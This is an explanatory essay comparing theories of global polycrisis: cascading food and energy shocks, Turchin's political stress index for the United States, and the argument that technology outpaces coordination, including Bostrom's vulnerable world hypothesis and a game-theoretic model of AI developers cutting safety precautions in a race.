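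Food prices remained volatile. Russia banned grain exports in August 2010 after a drought and record heat, and by spring 2011 food cost 20 percent more worldwide than in 2008. Homer-Dixon and his co-authors call the price rise a likely trigger of the uprisings that began in Tunisia and spread to nearly ten countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Most accounts of Tunisia name a different trigger, a street vendor who set himself on fire after officials took his goods, which would make high food prices a stress instead. The theory has no firm rule for distinguishing a stress from a trigger when a pressure lasts for several months.

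### The pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the climate

The second case runs from 2020 to 2022. Lockdowns closed factories and slowed ports while governments borrowed to support incomes, and in 2021 demand recovered faster than supply. Inflation was already rising when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The two countries had supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports. Russia also cut gas deliveries to Europe, which raised the cost of fertiliser because manufacturers use natural gas as a raw material. That spring a heatwave damaged India's wheat crop, and India banned wheat exports in May.

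In 2022, poor countries that had borrowed through the pandemic had to pay more for food, fuel and interest. Sri Lanka defaulted in May, and protesters drove out its president in July. The pandemic had kept tourists away, but the government had also contributed to the crisis by cutting taxes deeply in 2019 and banning chemical fertiliser in 2021.

When Lawrence and colleagues mapped these events as a network, the pandemic stood out because it affected so many other things, and inflation because so many things affected it. They are certain the crises are connected but write that "exactly how remains unclear".

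The evidence supports some of the connections better than others. There is no good evidence that the pandemic led Russia to invade, so the two largest shocks may have arrived close together by chance. The links help explain why the war probably did more damage to indebted food importers in 2022 than it would have done in 2019. That connects the harm from the two shocks, but it doesn't show that one shock caused the other. Finding out whether shocks cluster more than chance would allow would take counts over many years, not just two cases. The chain of events also weakened over time, as world food prices peaked in March 2022 and within a year had fallen below their level before the invasion.

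Climate has a smaller role in this case than in the theory. The Indian heatwave is a concrete link. According to the theory, warming also brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals and their viruses, and war diverts money and attention from cutting emissions. Both claims are reasonable, but these effects are slow and did little to shape events between 2020 and 2022.

### A live case in 2026

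Early in 2026 Homer-Dixon had a chance to apply the model to a crisis before the worst of the damage was done. Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz to most trade in retaliation for an American attack. Homer-Dixon and Collins trace the effects in *Cascade researchers warn of “bad-to-worse” crises in The New Republic*. About a third of the world's seaborne fertiliser trade passes through the strait, as do gas and sulphur that factories elsewhere need to make fertiliser. Fertiliser plants in South Asia shut down, and China restricted its own fertiliser exports to protect its farmers, much as food exporters had protected their consumers in 2008. American farmers planted less spring wheat than in any year since 1970.

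In *The fifth food mega-shock in 20 years?*, Husain (2026), writing as chief economist of the UN World Food Programme, expected the blockage to push tens of millions more people into acute hunger. *War on Iran*, a collection of guidance from the environmental research organisation World Resources Institute (WRI), cites estimates that higher prices may have pushed 45 million people into acute hunger. Such estimates usually come from models of what people can afford rather than from counts of the hungry.

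Homer-Dixon and Collins also warned of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world, and gave it an 80 percent chance of developing during the year. A war can't cause an El Niño, so if the two coincide, it is bad luck, an explanation Homer-Dixon objects to when others speak of a perfect storm. The model helps explain the size of the damage, because a drought does more harm to a crop already short of fertiliser, but it explains the timing less well.

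### Why today might differ from the 1970s

Lawrence and colleagues count the oil shocks of the 1970s as an earlier polycrisis. Conflict in the Middle East cut energy supplies and fed both inflation and stagnation. They think the present is more dangerous because the world's systems are more densely connected, their parts have become more alike, and people have since disturbed the Earth's climate and ecosystems.

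For connection they rely on figures from the World Bank and from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Several need correcting or updating.

| Measure | Figure in the paper | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Air freight | Up sixfold from 1980 to 2020, to 180 billion tonne-kilometres | The pandemic held down the 2020 figure |
| Air passengers | Nearly tripled from 1980 to 2020, to 1.8 billion | About 4.5 billion flew in 2019, some seven times as many as in 1980 |
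| Internet use | From almost nobody in 1980 to 60 percent of people in 2020 | About three-quarters by 2025 |
| Trade in goods | Up twelvefold from 1980 to 2022, to nearly $25 trillion | Includes inflation; without it, a little over threefold |
| Container traffic | More than tripled from 2000 to 2020, to almost 800 million standard containers | Counts a container each time a port handles it |

Some of the corrections strengthen the argument and others weaken it, and connection has plainly grown since 1980. The more serious difficulty is that trade has been roughly flat as a share of world output since 2008, so growing trade is a poor explanation for any worsening since then. Lawrence and his co-authors also list the partial separation of the American and Chinese economies among today's crises, so they treat both making and breaking links as dangerous. The two claims are compatible if systems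 come to rely on their links, but then a world with fewer connections would not necessarily be safer.

Links between societies also help them recover. A country whose harvest fails can buy grain abroad, a benefit Homer-Dixon and his co-authors acknowledge. But they worry that a crisis affecting everyone would leave nobody to help. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the rest of the world had money and expertise to spare. They expect such outside help to become rarer as societies grow more tightly linked, although most disasters are still local. Whether links do more to spread damage or to share the burden depends on the size of the shock and the shape of the network, which researchers have studied with mathematical models.

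A single fault can disable many systems if they are all alike, just as one disease can kill every plant in a field of identical ones. In a mixed field, some would survive. Firms tend to choose the same seeds, software and investments because these are cheapest or because everyone else uses them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital appointments around the world. But standard parts also make repair easier, and a fix was available within hours.

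The disturbed climate is the clearest difference from the 1970s, since scientists can measure it without deciding what counts as a crisis. The Earth now takes in more heat than it gives off. The 2023 paper put the gap at about 0.9 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, and the 2024 version at 1.36. Both figures come from the climate scientist James Hansen and his co-authors. The UN's climate panel gave an average of about 0.8 for 2006 to 2018. The gap has been growing, so the estimates differ partly because they cover different years, but all of them mean continued warming.

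### A rival definition of crisis

Mark, Hoyer and colleagues (2025) accept much of this model, including its stresses, triggers and entanglement. But they define a crisis as a period of high and usually rising risk, in which people must make urgent decisions to avoid a severe outcome. If that outcome occurs, they call it a disaster or a catastrophe. They also doubt the picture of the ball in its hollow, because societies are always changing and may have no resting state to return to.

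The choice of definition changes which events count as crises. The rival definition covers near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. It also covers climate change, because governments already face the decisions that will limit it. Lawrence and his co-authors treat warming as a stress, and count the sudden harms it helps to cause as the crises.

Counting dangerous periods as crises, even when no harm follows, also changes what researchers can learn. If ten governments face a threatened famine and six buy grain in time, a researcher who counts only harm will record the four famines. One who counts dangerous periods will record all ten cases and can ask what the six governments did differently. The drawback is that someone has to judge how high a risk was. Lawrence and colleagues worry about who does the judging, since officials who declare migration a crisis, for example, can use the word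 to justify measures that normal politics would not allow.

The definitions differ most over when a polycrisis ends. In the ball-and-hollow model, it ends when the systems settle. Mark, Hoyer and colleagues think that warming and ecological damage have made the condition permanent, with only temporary recoveries. If they are right, "the world is in a polycrisis" will stay true for the lifetime of everyone now living, and the statement will no longer be useful as a warning of something about to happen. It would also be impossible to calculate a reproduction number for crises, because there would be no separate events to count. The Cascade Institute still defines a global polycrisis by harm, though its *Polycrisis* page now refers to "major human harm" where the 2023 paper referred to humanity's prospects.

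The main strength of the rival definition is that it takes decisions into account. Mark, Hoyer and colleagues compare societies that faced the cold and erratic weather of the Little Ice Age, from roughly the sixteenth to the eighteenth century. Many governments failed to relieve hunger, and famine and violence followed. China's Ming and Qing dynasties ran public granaries that fed people after bad harvests, and Denmark adapted its shipping to icy seas and prospered. These are selected examples, and the countries differed in more than their policies, but they suggest that a model of stresses and triggers should also include how well a government responds.

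## The view that pressures inside a society build towards breakdown

A government that handles a famine or a bank failure badly may have been losing the ability to respond for decades. *Structural-demographic theory* tries to explain how this happens. Goldstone, whose work on revolutions Homer-Dixon borrowed, developed the theory. Peter Turchin, who began his career modelling plant and animal populations, turned much of it into equations. In their account, trouble grows within a society through slow changes in wages, the number of people competing for power and the state's finances, while a war, a bad harvest or a financial panic mostly determines when it breaks out.

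In *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), Goldstone compared state breakdowns in England, France, Turkey and China between 1600 and 1850 and found the same pattern in all four. England's population grew from about 3 million in the 1550s to more than 5 million a century later. Workers became plentiful and their real wages fell, more gentlemen wanted offices than the crown could supply, and rising prices reduced the real value of royal revenue. When the Scots rebelled in the late 1630s, Charles I could not afford to fight them and had to summon a hostile parliament, and by 1642 England was in civil war.

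Goldstone compared this to an earthquake, in which strain builds for years before a sudden slip. Turchin takes up the comparison in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (2013). Like Homer-Dixon and his colleagues, he thinks analysts can project the slow pressures but not the triggers. He adds that the pressures cause many of the triggers.

The theory is appealing because it can explain why similar shocks end so differently. The Great Depression put about a quarter of American workers out of a job, yet the decades after it were unusually calm. Turchin estimates that wages were then rising faster than output per person and that the elite was shrinking as a share of the population. The recession of 2007 to 2009 was milder, but it came after thirty years in which both trends had run the other way, and a much angrier period followed. The Depression also helped bring Hitler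 to power, and a full test of the theory would need German data to see whether it can explain that too.

### How the pressures feed one another

Turchin starts with the *relative wage*, a typical worker's pay divided by economic output (GDP) per person. If output per person grows by half while pay grows by a tenth, the relative wage falls by 27 percent, even though the worker can buy more than before.

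The relative wage falls when more people want work than employers need. In the United States, the baby boomers began looking for jobs after 1965, just as a change in the law let in more immigrants. Politics also affected wages. By the early 1980s employers were illegally firing union supporters in about one in three campaigns to unionise a workplace, and inflation had eroded a minimum wage that had doubled in real terms between 1950 and 1970. Turchin finds that output per person, the balance of supply and demand for labour, and the minimum wage (a stand-in for political attitudes) together account for 98 percent of the variation in real wages since 1927. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because series that trend over decades tend to fit one another well.

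Low relative wages leave more income for employers and owners. This makes it easier for lucky or hard-working people to become rich, so the elite grows. Turchin calls the result *elite overproduction*, meaning that a society has more elites and would-be elites than positions for them. In his models of both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the elite starts to grow about 20 years after the relative wage starts to fall.

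At first the elite does well because it has a larger surplus to divide. Once the elite grows faster than the surplus, the average share shrinks, a few members pull far ahead and many fall behind. Competitive spending also raises the income needed to keep up. Some of those who fall behind become *counter-elites*, people who turn against an order that has no place for them, and they find followers among people whose relative wages are falling.

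Both the elite and the public put strain on the state. Turchin treats the state as a separate part of the system because, as he told Salon (2015), it has its own agency. He thinks Marxists miss this when they reduce it to a tool of the elite. Rival factions block budgets, as in the American government shutdown of 2013, and the public loses trust. Lenders might then doubt that the government will repay them. A state without money can't do much for poor households or create posts for ambitious graduates, so its weakness adds to the other two pressures. A sudden collapse of state finances helped set off both the English Civil War and the French Revolution.

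### The political stress index

Goldstone proposed a single number for all this, and Turchin changed its formula in 2013. The *political stress index*, written Ψ, is the product of three terms:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP is mass mobilisation potential, the pressure from the general population. EMP is elite mobilisation potential, and SFD is state fiscal distress. Each term has its own formula:

- MMP = (1/w) × (N_urb/N) × A
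- EMP = (1/ε) × E/(s × N)
- SFD = (Y/G) × D

| Symbol | Meaning | Turchin's source for the modern United States |
|---|---|---|
| w | Relative wage | Pay of production workers and GDP per person |
| N_urb/N | Share of the population (N) living in cities | Official statistics |
| A | Share of the population aged 20 to 29 | Census |
| ε | Average elite income divided by GDP per person | His model |
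| E | Number of people in the elite | His model, as a share of the population |
| s | Government employees per head of population | Constant, so it drops out |
| Y/G | State debt (Y) divided by GDP (G) | US Treasury |
| D | Public distrust of the state | Pew surveys |

The formula includes city dwellers and people in their twenties because crowds gather more easily in cities and young people are easier to radicalise.

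If each of the three terms rises by half, the index becomes 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, times as high. If only one term rises by half, the index also rises by half. Each term is itself a product, so even modest changes in its factors compound. The modern American version multiplies seven quantities, and a 19 percent rise in each would also make the index about 3.4 times as high.

Only changes in the index are meaningful. Turchin gives no level at which a society breaks down, and because the terms have no natural units, the index can't show whether one country is closer to collapse than another.

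### Two runs on American history

Turchin first modelled the pre-Civil War period in four north-eastern states. As farmland filled up, young people moved to the cities, and the relative wage fell from about 1820. The elite's share of the population rose from roughly 1 percent around 1840 to 2 percent by 1860. The index stayed low until 1840 and rose sharply in the 1850s.

Slavery, which most historians regard as the cause of the American Civil War, does not appear in the model. Turchin concentrates on the North because he thinks the main pressures arose there. A defender could say that the model explains why decades-old compromises over slavery failed in the 1850s, but nothing in the model tests that.

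In the second run, which covers 1958 to 2012, the index rises after 1980 and very quickly after 2000. The elite's share of the population in the model roughly triples after 1980, and Turchin compares this with data he had not put into the model. Between 1983 and 2007, the share of households worth more than $1 million in constant dollars rose from 2.9 to 6.3 percent, and the share worth more than $5 million rose from 0.29 to 1.26 percent. The number of candidates for the House of Representatives increased from 1,233 in 2000 to 1,897 in 2010, then fell to 1,711 in 2012.

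In 2010 Turchin had used this approach to forecast a decade of growing instability.

### The United States now

Turchin's popular book *End Times* (2023) attributes these trends to a "wealth pump" that moves income from workers to the rich. It reports that the number of American households worth at least $10 million, adjusted for inflation, grew more than tenfold between 1983 and 2019, to nearly 700,000. A review in Compact calls the book's warning about inequality unsurprising and its claim about surplus elites more novel.

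Peter Turchin's recent essays, listed on his website as *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory*, apply the idea to both political camps. In one from October 2025, he describes Donald Trump's movement as having seized power. In another, he attributes much of the socialist Zohran Mamdani's victory in New York's mayoral election to young graduates who earn barely enough to live on. In *How Do Societies End “End Times”?* (2025), he compares a society entering crisis to a massive ball rolling down a narrow valley, which is very hard to stop or deflect. At the crisis point the valley opens onto many exits, some of them peaceful, but most lead through a long period of disintegration. This is gloomier than his 2013 paper, in which he argued that government policy could still prevent the fall. Goldstone also expects turmoil, and says in an ECPS interview, *Professor Goldstone*, that the world's turn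 to authoritarian rule may set off a revolutionary movement.

The theory concerns one society at a time, so it supports a claim about worldwide convergence only if pressures are rising in many countries at once. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, found no appreciable pressure towards unrest in present-day Poland. One country can't show whether pressures are rising in most others, but the result suggests that the American trend is not universal.

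Artificial intelligence could raise the elite term in Turchin's formula by removing the junior jobs from which graduates used to rise. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, warn that it threatens the meritocracy. In the theory, a shortage of good posts has the same effect as a surplus of graduates. The formula would capture only part of this shortage, because the positions it counts are government jobs. Lost openings in law or software would affect it only by lowering elite incomes.

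### Objections and replies

The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, argues that Turchin switches between two definitions of the elite. If it means people with high incomes or degrees, Mounk says, American graduates are doing well. About 5 percent of those aged 22 to 27 are unemployed, and the share working in jobs that don't require a degree is no higher than it was three decades ago. If it means holders of rare positions, he says, there have always been too many aspiring actors, poets and professors. He adds that Trump's new supporters are mostly working-class voters, few of them frustrated lawyers or academics.

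That last point is weaker than the others, since the theory expects discontented workers to follow leaders from a rival elite. The unemployment figures are harder for Turchin to answer. He can reply that averages hide the competition because a few winners take most of the gains, but then he needs data on the losers, which are scarce. *Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model* (2025) notes that there is little detailed evidence on how political power is distributed. In a friendlier criticism, *Elite Overproduction and the Future of the Humanities* (2026), the historian Steven Mintz argues that surpluses of educated people are nothing new, and that their fate has depended less on their numbers than on whether institutions could absorb them. This fits Turchin's definition, which compares aspirants with positions, better than it fits the popular version, which blames universities. Turchin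 opposes restricting access to university.

Turchin calculated the size of the elite in the modern American index from the relative wage instead of counting its members, so one series, the pay of production workers relative to output, drives two of the index's three terms. The size of the elite also enters the elite term twice, because a larger elite means more competitors and a lower average elite income. If the elite triples, this term becomes nine times as large, before accounting for the larger surplus the elite shares. Much of the steep rise in the index could therefore come from the way Turchin built it.

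Better data can fix this in principle, and Stachowiak and Pasek used direct figures for the elite in present-day Poland instead of simulated ones. Turchin also cites trends outside the formula. In *Why Unrest and Political Violence Is Predicted to Peak in the 2020s* (2016), he counts about 40 American social indicators that changed direction in the 1970s, and he has since compared well-being across countries by average height, which depends on childhood health and nutrition. With about 40 indicators, the change is unlikely to be an artefact of one data series, but they don't show that it leads to violence.

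Government debt is a questionable measure of distress in a rich country. Across countries, rising debt is associated with a higher chance of armed revolution in developing economies but a lower chance in developed economies, which can borrow to get through difficult periods.

Turchin assumes that the three pressures multiply and does not compare this formula with others. A product suits Goldstone's finding that revolutions need all three kinds of distress at once, because a low value of one term holds the whole index down. A sum treats the pressures as substitutes. If the three terms start equal, and popular pressure triples while fiscal pressure falls to a third and elite pressure stays the same, the product is unchanged but the sum rises by 44 percent. Only cases in which the pressures moved in different directions can show which formula is better, and in modern America they mostly rose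 together. The Civil War run also helps little, since Turchin held the state term constant because he saw no fiscal crisis. By his account, the deadliest conflict in American history came with only two of the three pressures.

Multiplying also compounds errors. If an analyst overestimates each term by 20 percent, the index comes out 73 percent too high.

The most serious doubt is that the theory may have been fitted to known outcomes. Turchin acknowledges that he chose some settings in his models by looking at the data, and a researcher who knows that a civil war came in 1861 can find pressures that rose before it. Researchers have just as much freedom in choosing which outcome to measure. *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (Turchin, 2012) covers 1,590 riots, lynchings and other violent events. Mounk objects that in the northern states such events peaked around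 1825 to 1835 and then declined, while the pressure in the model was still rising. Turchin's chart of the 1850s also uses a qualitative index of conflict between North and South, which includes fighting in Kansas and John Brown's raid in Virginia, both outside the four states he modelled.

Turchin's main defence has been to test the theory on more cases. When the historian Bret Devereaux criticised his search for support in the ancient world, Turchin replied in *On Testing Theories in History* that he had focused mainly on US history since 1789. That answers Devereaux, but it means the theory relies heavily on evidence from one country. Other researchers have since applied the index elsewhere. *Modelling Social Pressures* (Ortmans and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Britain, and Stachowiak and Pasek found that a version using partial historical data matched the fall of Polish communism remarkably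 well, though they too knew the date in advance.

A forecast avoids that problem. In September 2025 Georg Orlandi and Turchin published a stress index for Japan with projections to 2050 under several scenarios, and they plan to check the projections after ten years. Japan is a useful choice because it has been politically calm for decades despite its debts.

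## The view that technology outruns the capacity to coordinate

A third group of writers thinks technology matters more than the pressures in Turchin's index. People can do far more to nature and to one another than their ancestors could, but their ability to agree on limits has grown slowly. On this view, climate change, arms races and the dangers of AI all come from that gap. Turchin's index has no term for technology. The pressures in it helped bring down Charles I, whose soldiers fought with pikes and muskets, and they would work in much the same way in a country with nuclear weapons.

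The strongest case for the view starts from the fact that introducing a technology is easier than limiting it. A single laboratory or company can introduce one within a few years, and nobody can un-invent it. Limiting its use takes lasting agreement among everyone able to misuse it. Negotiators need time to explain why a limit is necessary, draft one and set up inspections, and one reluctant country can hold up the rest for decades. As a technology gets cheaper, more people can misuse it, so more of them have to agree. Meanwhile, anyone who holds back alone falls behind competitors.

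The gap between technology and the capacity to coordinate explains the deadliest trends on the usual lists better than it explains the rest. Climate change fits well, because each person who burns fuel gets the benefit and shares the damage with everyone else. Arms races and engineered viruses fit too. Ageing does not, since it follows from longer lives and smaller families, and no treaty would have prevented it. Nor does government debt, which existed long before the technologies in question. Morin and Kern considered whether runaway technology was the root of the world's problems and decided that it was only one of several. Technology also helps people coordinate, as when satellites let governments count one another's missile silos.

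### Two ways of failing to coordinate

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each developing a powerful AI system. Each can either take full safety precautions, which slows it down, or cut them. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the companies, with A's result first.

| | B keeps its precautions | B cuts them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its precautions** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts them** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

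Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to keep or cut their precautions. If B keeps its precautions, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by cutting them. If B cuts, A gets 0 by keeping and 1 by cutting. A does better by cutting whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both cut and get 1 when they could have had 3 by keeping their precautions. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust does not solve the problem, because a company that is certain its rival will keep its precautions still does better by cutting its own.

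Suppose the only change is that a company that rushes alone wins the race with a system so unreliable that winning is worth only 2.

| | B keeps its precautions | B cuts them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its precautions** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A cuts them** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best to keep its precautions if B keeps its own (3 against 2) and to cut them if B cuts its own (1 against 0). Neither company gains by switching alone, whether both are careful or both are reckless. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each could leave to catch a hare. With these numbers, A should keep its precautions if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

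To get both sides out of the prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for cutting precautions would lower the result of cutting alone from 4 to 2 and the result of cutting together from 1 to −1. Each company would then do better by being careful, whatever the other did. A regulator or a court can impose such a penalty on companies in one country, but no one has that power over rival states. Repeated dealings can sometimes take the place of a penalty. If each company threatens to cut precautions in every later round once the other has done so, the threat deters both as long as each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. The threat does not work in a race that one side wins for good, because there is no later round in which to carry it out.

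In the stag hunt, neither company wants to cheat once it is sure that the other is keeping its precautions. Inspectors who can confirm that both are doing so would therefore be enough, without any penalty. Arms control treaties often rely on inspection for the same reason.

An outside observer would find it hard to tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, because in both, two companies may be rushing and blaming each other. Executives in a stag hunt would say they are willing to slow down if their rivals do. Executives in a prisoner's dilemma have good reason to say the same, because a rival who believed them might slow down first.

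### The urn of inventions

The best-known version of the technology view comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

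Bostrom's main illustration is a different history of the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that a bomb would take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason. After the first few cities burned, the police would have searched homes for glass and batteries.

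The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
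- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He distinguishes four ways it could happen.

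| Type | Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | People who want mass destruction get the means for it | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
| 2a | A safe first strike | A few powerful states have reason to attack first | Global governance |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Very many people each gain from doing a little harm | Global governance, with enforcement at home |
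| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A technology has a hidden danger that its users don't suspect | More caution, if others are equally cautious |

The two kinds of coordination failure correspond to types 2a and 2b. Type 2b, worse global warming, is a prisoner's dilemma with billions of players. Type 2a, the first strike, is closer to a stag hunt, because each state's main reason to attack is fear that the other will. Bostrom says the danger would shrink if the two states felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In a variant he imagines, a state could also profit from a nuclear attack, and goodwill would no longer be enough.

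Bostrom's Type 0 vulnerability involves no failure to coordinate. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. In 1942 physicists had calculated that an atomic explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, and Bostrom thinks the world was lucky that the mistake was not in that calculation. Even perfectly united governments can make such errors, so better coordination would not give people control over every technology they develop.

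The Type 1 danger depends mostly on how many people would use a destructive technology and how many it would take to cause devastation. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Bostrom estimates that persuading half of them to change their minds would cut the danger by only 5 or 10 percent, since nobody knows whether a given technology would need one such person or 100,000 to cause devastation. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, going from 8,000 willing people to 4,000 prevents devastation only if the technology needs between 4,000 and 8,000 of them, which is a small part of the range.

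Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. As far as he knows, no civilisation has yet destroyed itself with its own invention. That is somewhat reassuring, but no number of harmless inventions could refute a claim about what will happen "at some point". Because the hypothesis gives no date, it also lends little support to the idea of a crisis within ten years.

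### The danger in the remedies

Bostrom thinks halting all invention would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. For example, companies could make DNA to order under close supervision instead of selling DNA-making machines to anyone. But he sees this as a way to gain time. He thinks general protection would require extremely reliable policing within countries and a global authority able to stop states from endangering everyone.

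In his example of such policing, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer. If an algorithm detected something suspicious, an officer would look at the recording and could send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output, and might pay for itself by reducing crime.

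The obvious objection is that these remedies would be ideal for a tyrant, and Bostrom concedes much of it. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make it impossible for people with unpopular beliefs to hide. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country to show a better alternative. He also grants that strong control at home could make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively. He does not say whether the remedies would be worth these risks.

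The objection can be taken further than Bostrom takes it. He counts ideologies and institutional designs as technologies, so a system of total surveillance could itself be a black ball. Without electronic surveillance, the Khmer Rouge killed around a fifth or more of Cambodia's people in under four years, a higher proportion than his threshold for devastation. A state that locks up people on weak suspicion may also create some of the enemies it is looking for.

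Bostrom's best reply is that if a blogger published a simple recipe for a deadly virus, governments might have only days to respond, which is too little time to build a global surveillance system. He suggests that states could build the capacity beforehand and leave most of it unused, though he admits that its existence would make oppression more likely. The choice depends on whether a civilization-destroying technology or a lasting tyranny is more likely, and there is no good estimate of either. The case is stronger for narrow measures, such as screening staff at laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, because they reduce a known risk and are of little use to an aspiring dictator.

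### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

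A large µ means skill matters much more than corner-cutting. The last quantity is enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so when e is 1 the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The solution to the model is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With e = 1 and µ = 1, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's will each win half the time if both choose complete safety. The winner's AI always works, so each team's expected payoff is 0.5. But if only one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.536, which gives its rival a reason to cut safety too.

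Each small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut, and winning is worth s. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by half its size, because the extra risk matters only if the team wins, which it does half the time. Teams therefore gain from cutting safety until s falls to one half. At that point the chance of disaster is 50 percent and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both stayed completely safe. In general, when teams know nothing about capabilities, they settle on s = µ/(en), or on complete safety if µ is at least as large as en.

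The formula shows why more teams raise the danger. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning will probably not build the AI, so it loses less by making its own project riskier. Enmity also raises the danger, because hostile teams will accept more risk to keep a rival from winning.

The risk a team takes depends on whether it knows its rivals' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, because it would otherwise lose. If all capabilities are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. With e = 1, a team that is ahead by 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level a rival that took no precautions could overtake it. The table applies the model's formulas to a few cases.

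| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's strength, including their own, but the other effects have exceptions. In the third row, where enmity is milder, teams that know everyone's strength are safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own strength. With e = 1 and µ = 10, the chance of disaster is about 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams gamble and the strongest of five is rarely weak.

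The finding about knowledge is compatible with the remedy for a stag hunt, which is to let rivals see more. Rivals build trust by learning about each other's precautions, while the knowledge that does harm in the model is about capabilities. Inspectors could in principle certify a company's safety measures without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough. In practice this would be difficult, because examining the precautions closely tends to reveal a good deal about the system, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust.

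Nobody has measured µ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objected that teams need some safety to build anything that works in the real world. To the extent that this is true, competition would push companies towards those precautions, but still away from any that customers can't see, such as tests for rare disasters.

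### Moloch and the metacrisis

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander generalised the problem beyond weapons and AI in a 2014 essay, *Meditations on Moloch*. Moloch was an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Alexander uses the name for any competition that forces people to sacrifice something they value in order to keep up.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. The waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so the pollution wipes out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every owner installs one, each farm earns $700. An owner who then switches off his filter earns $999, while the others earn $699. Once 400 owners have switched off their filters, the farms without filters earn $600, less than when everyone was filtering. Even so, any of them would lose another $299 a month by switching the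 filter back on.

This is the game in the first payoff table, but with a thousand players. Alexander thinks much of what people value has survived such competitions partly because resources were sometimes abundant and partly because there were physical limits on how far anyone could be exploited. He expects technology to remove those limits. He doubts that human institutions can overcome the competition in the long run, and hopes for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to end it. Such an AI would be a form of Bostrom's global authority, so the same objection applies.

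He underrates ordinary people's ability to solve these problems. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems whose users had made and enforced their own rules, sometimes for centuries, without a government or a private owner in charge. Her successful cases were mostly small communities whose members could watch one another and expected to stay. AI developers are also few, but they work in rival countries, and much of their work is hard to observe.

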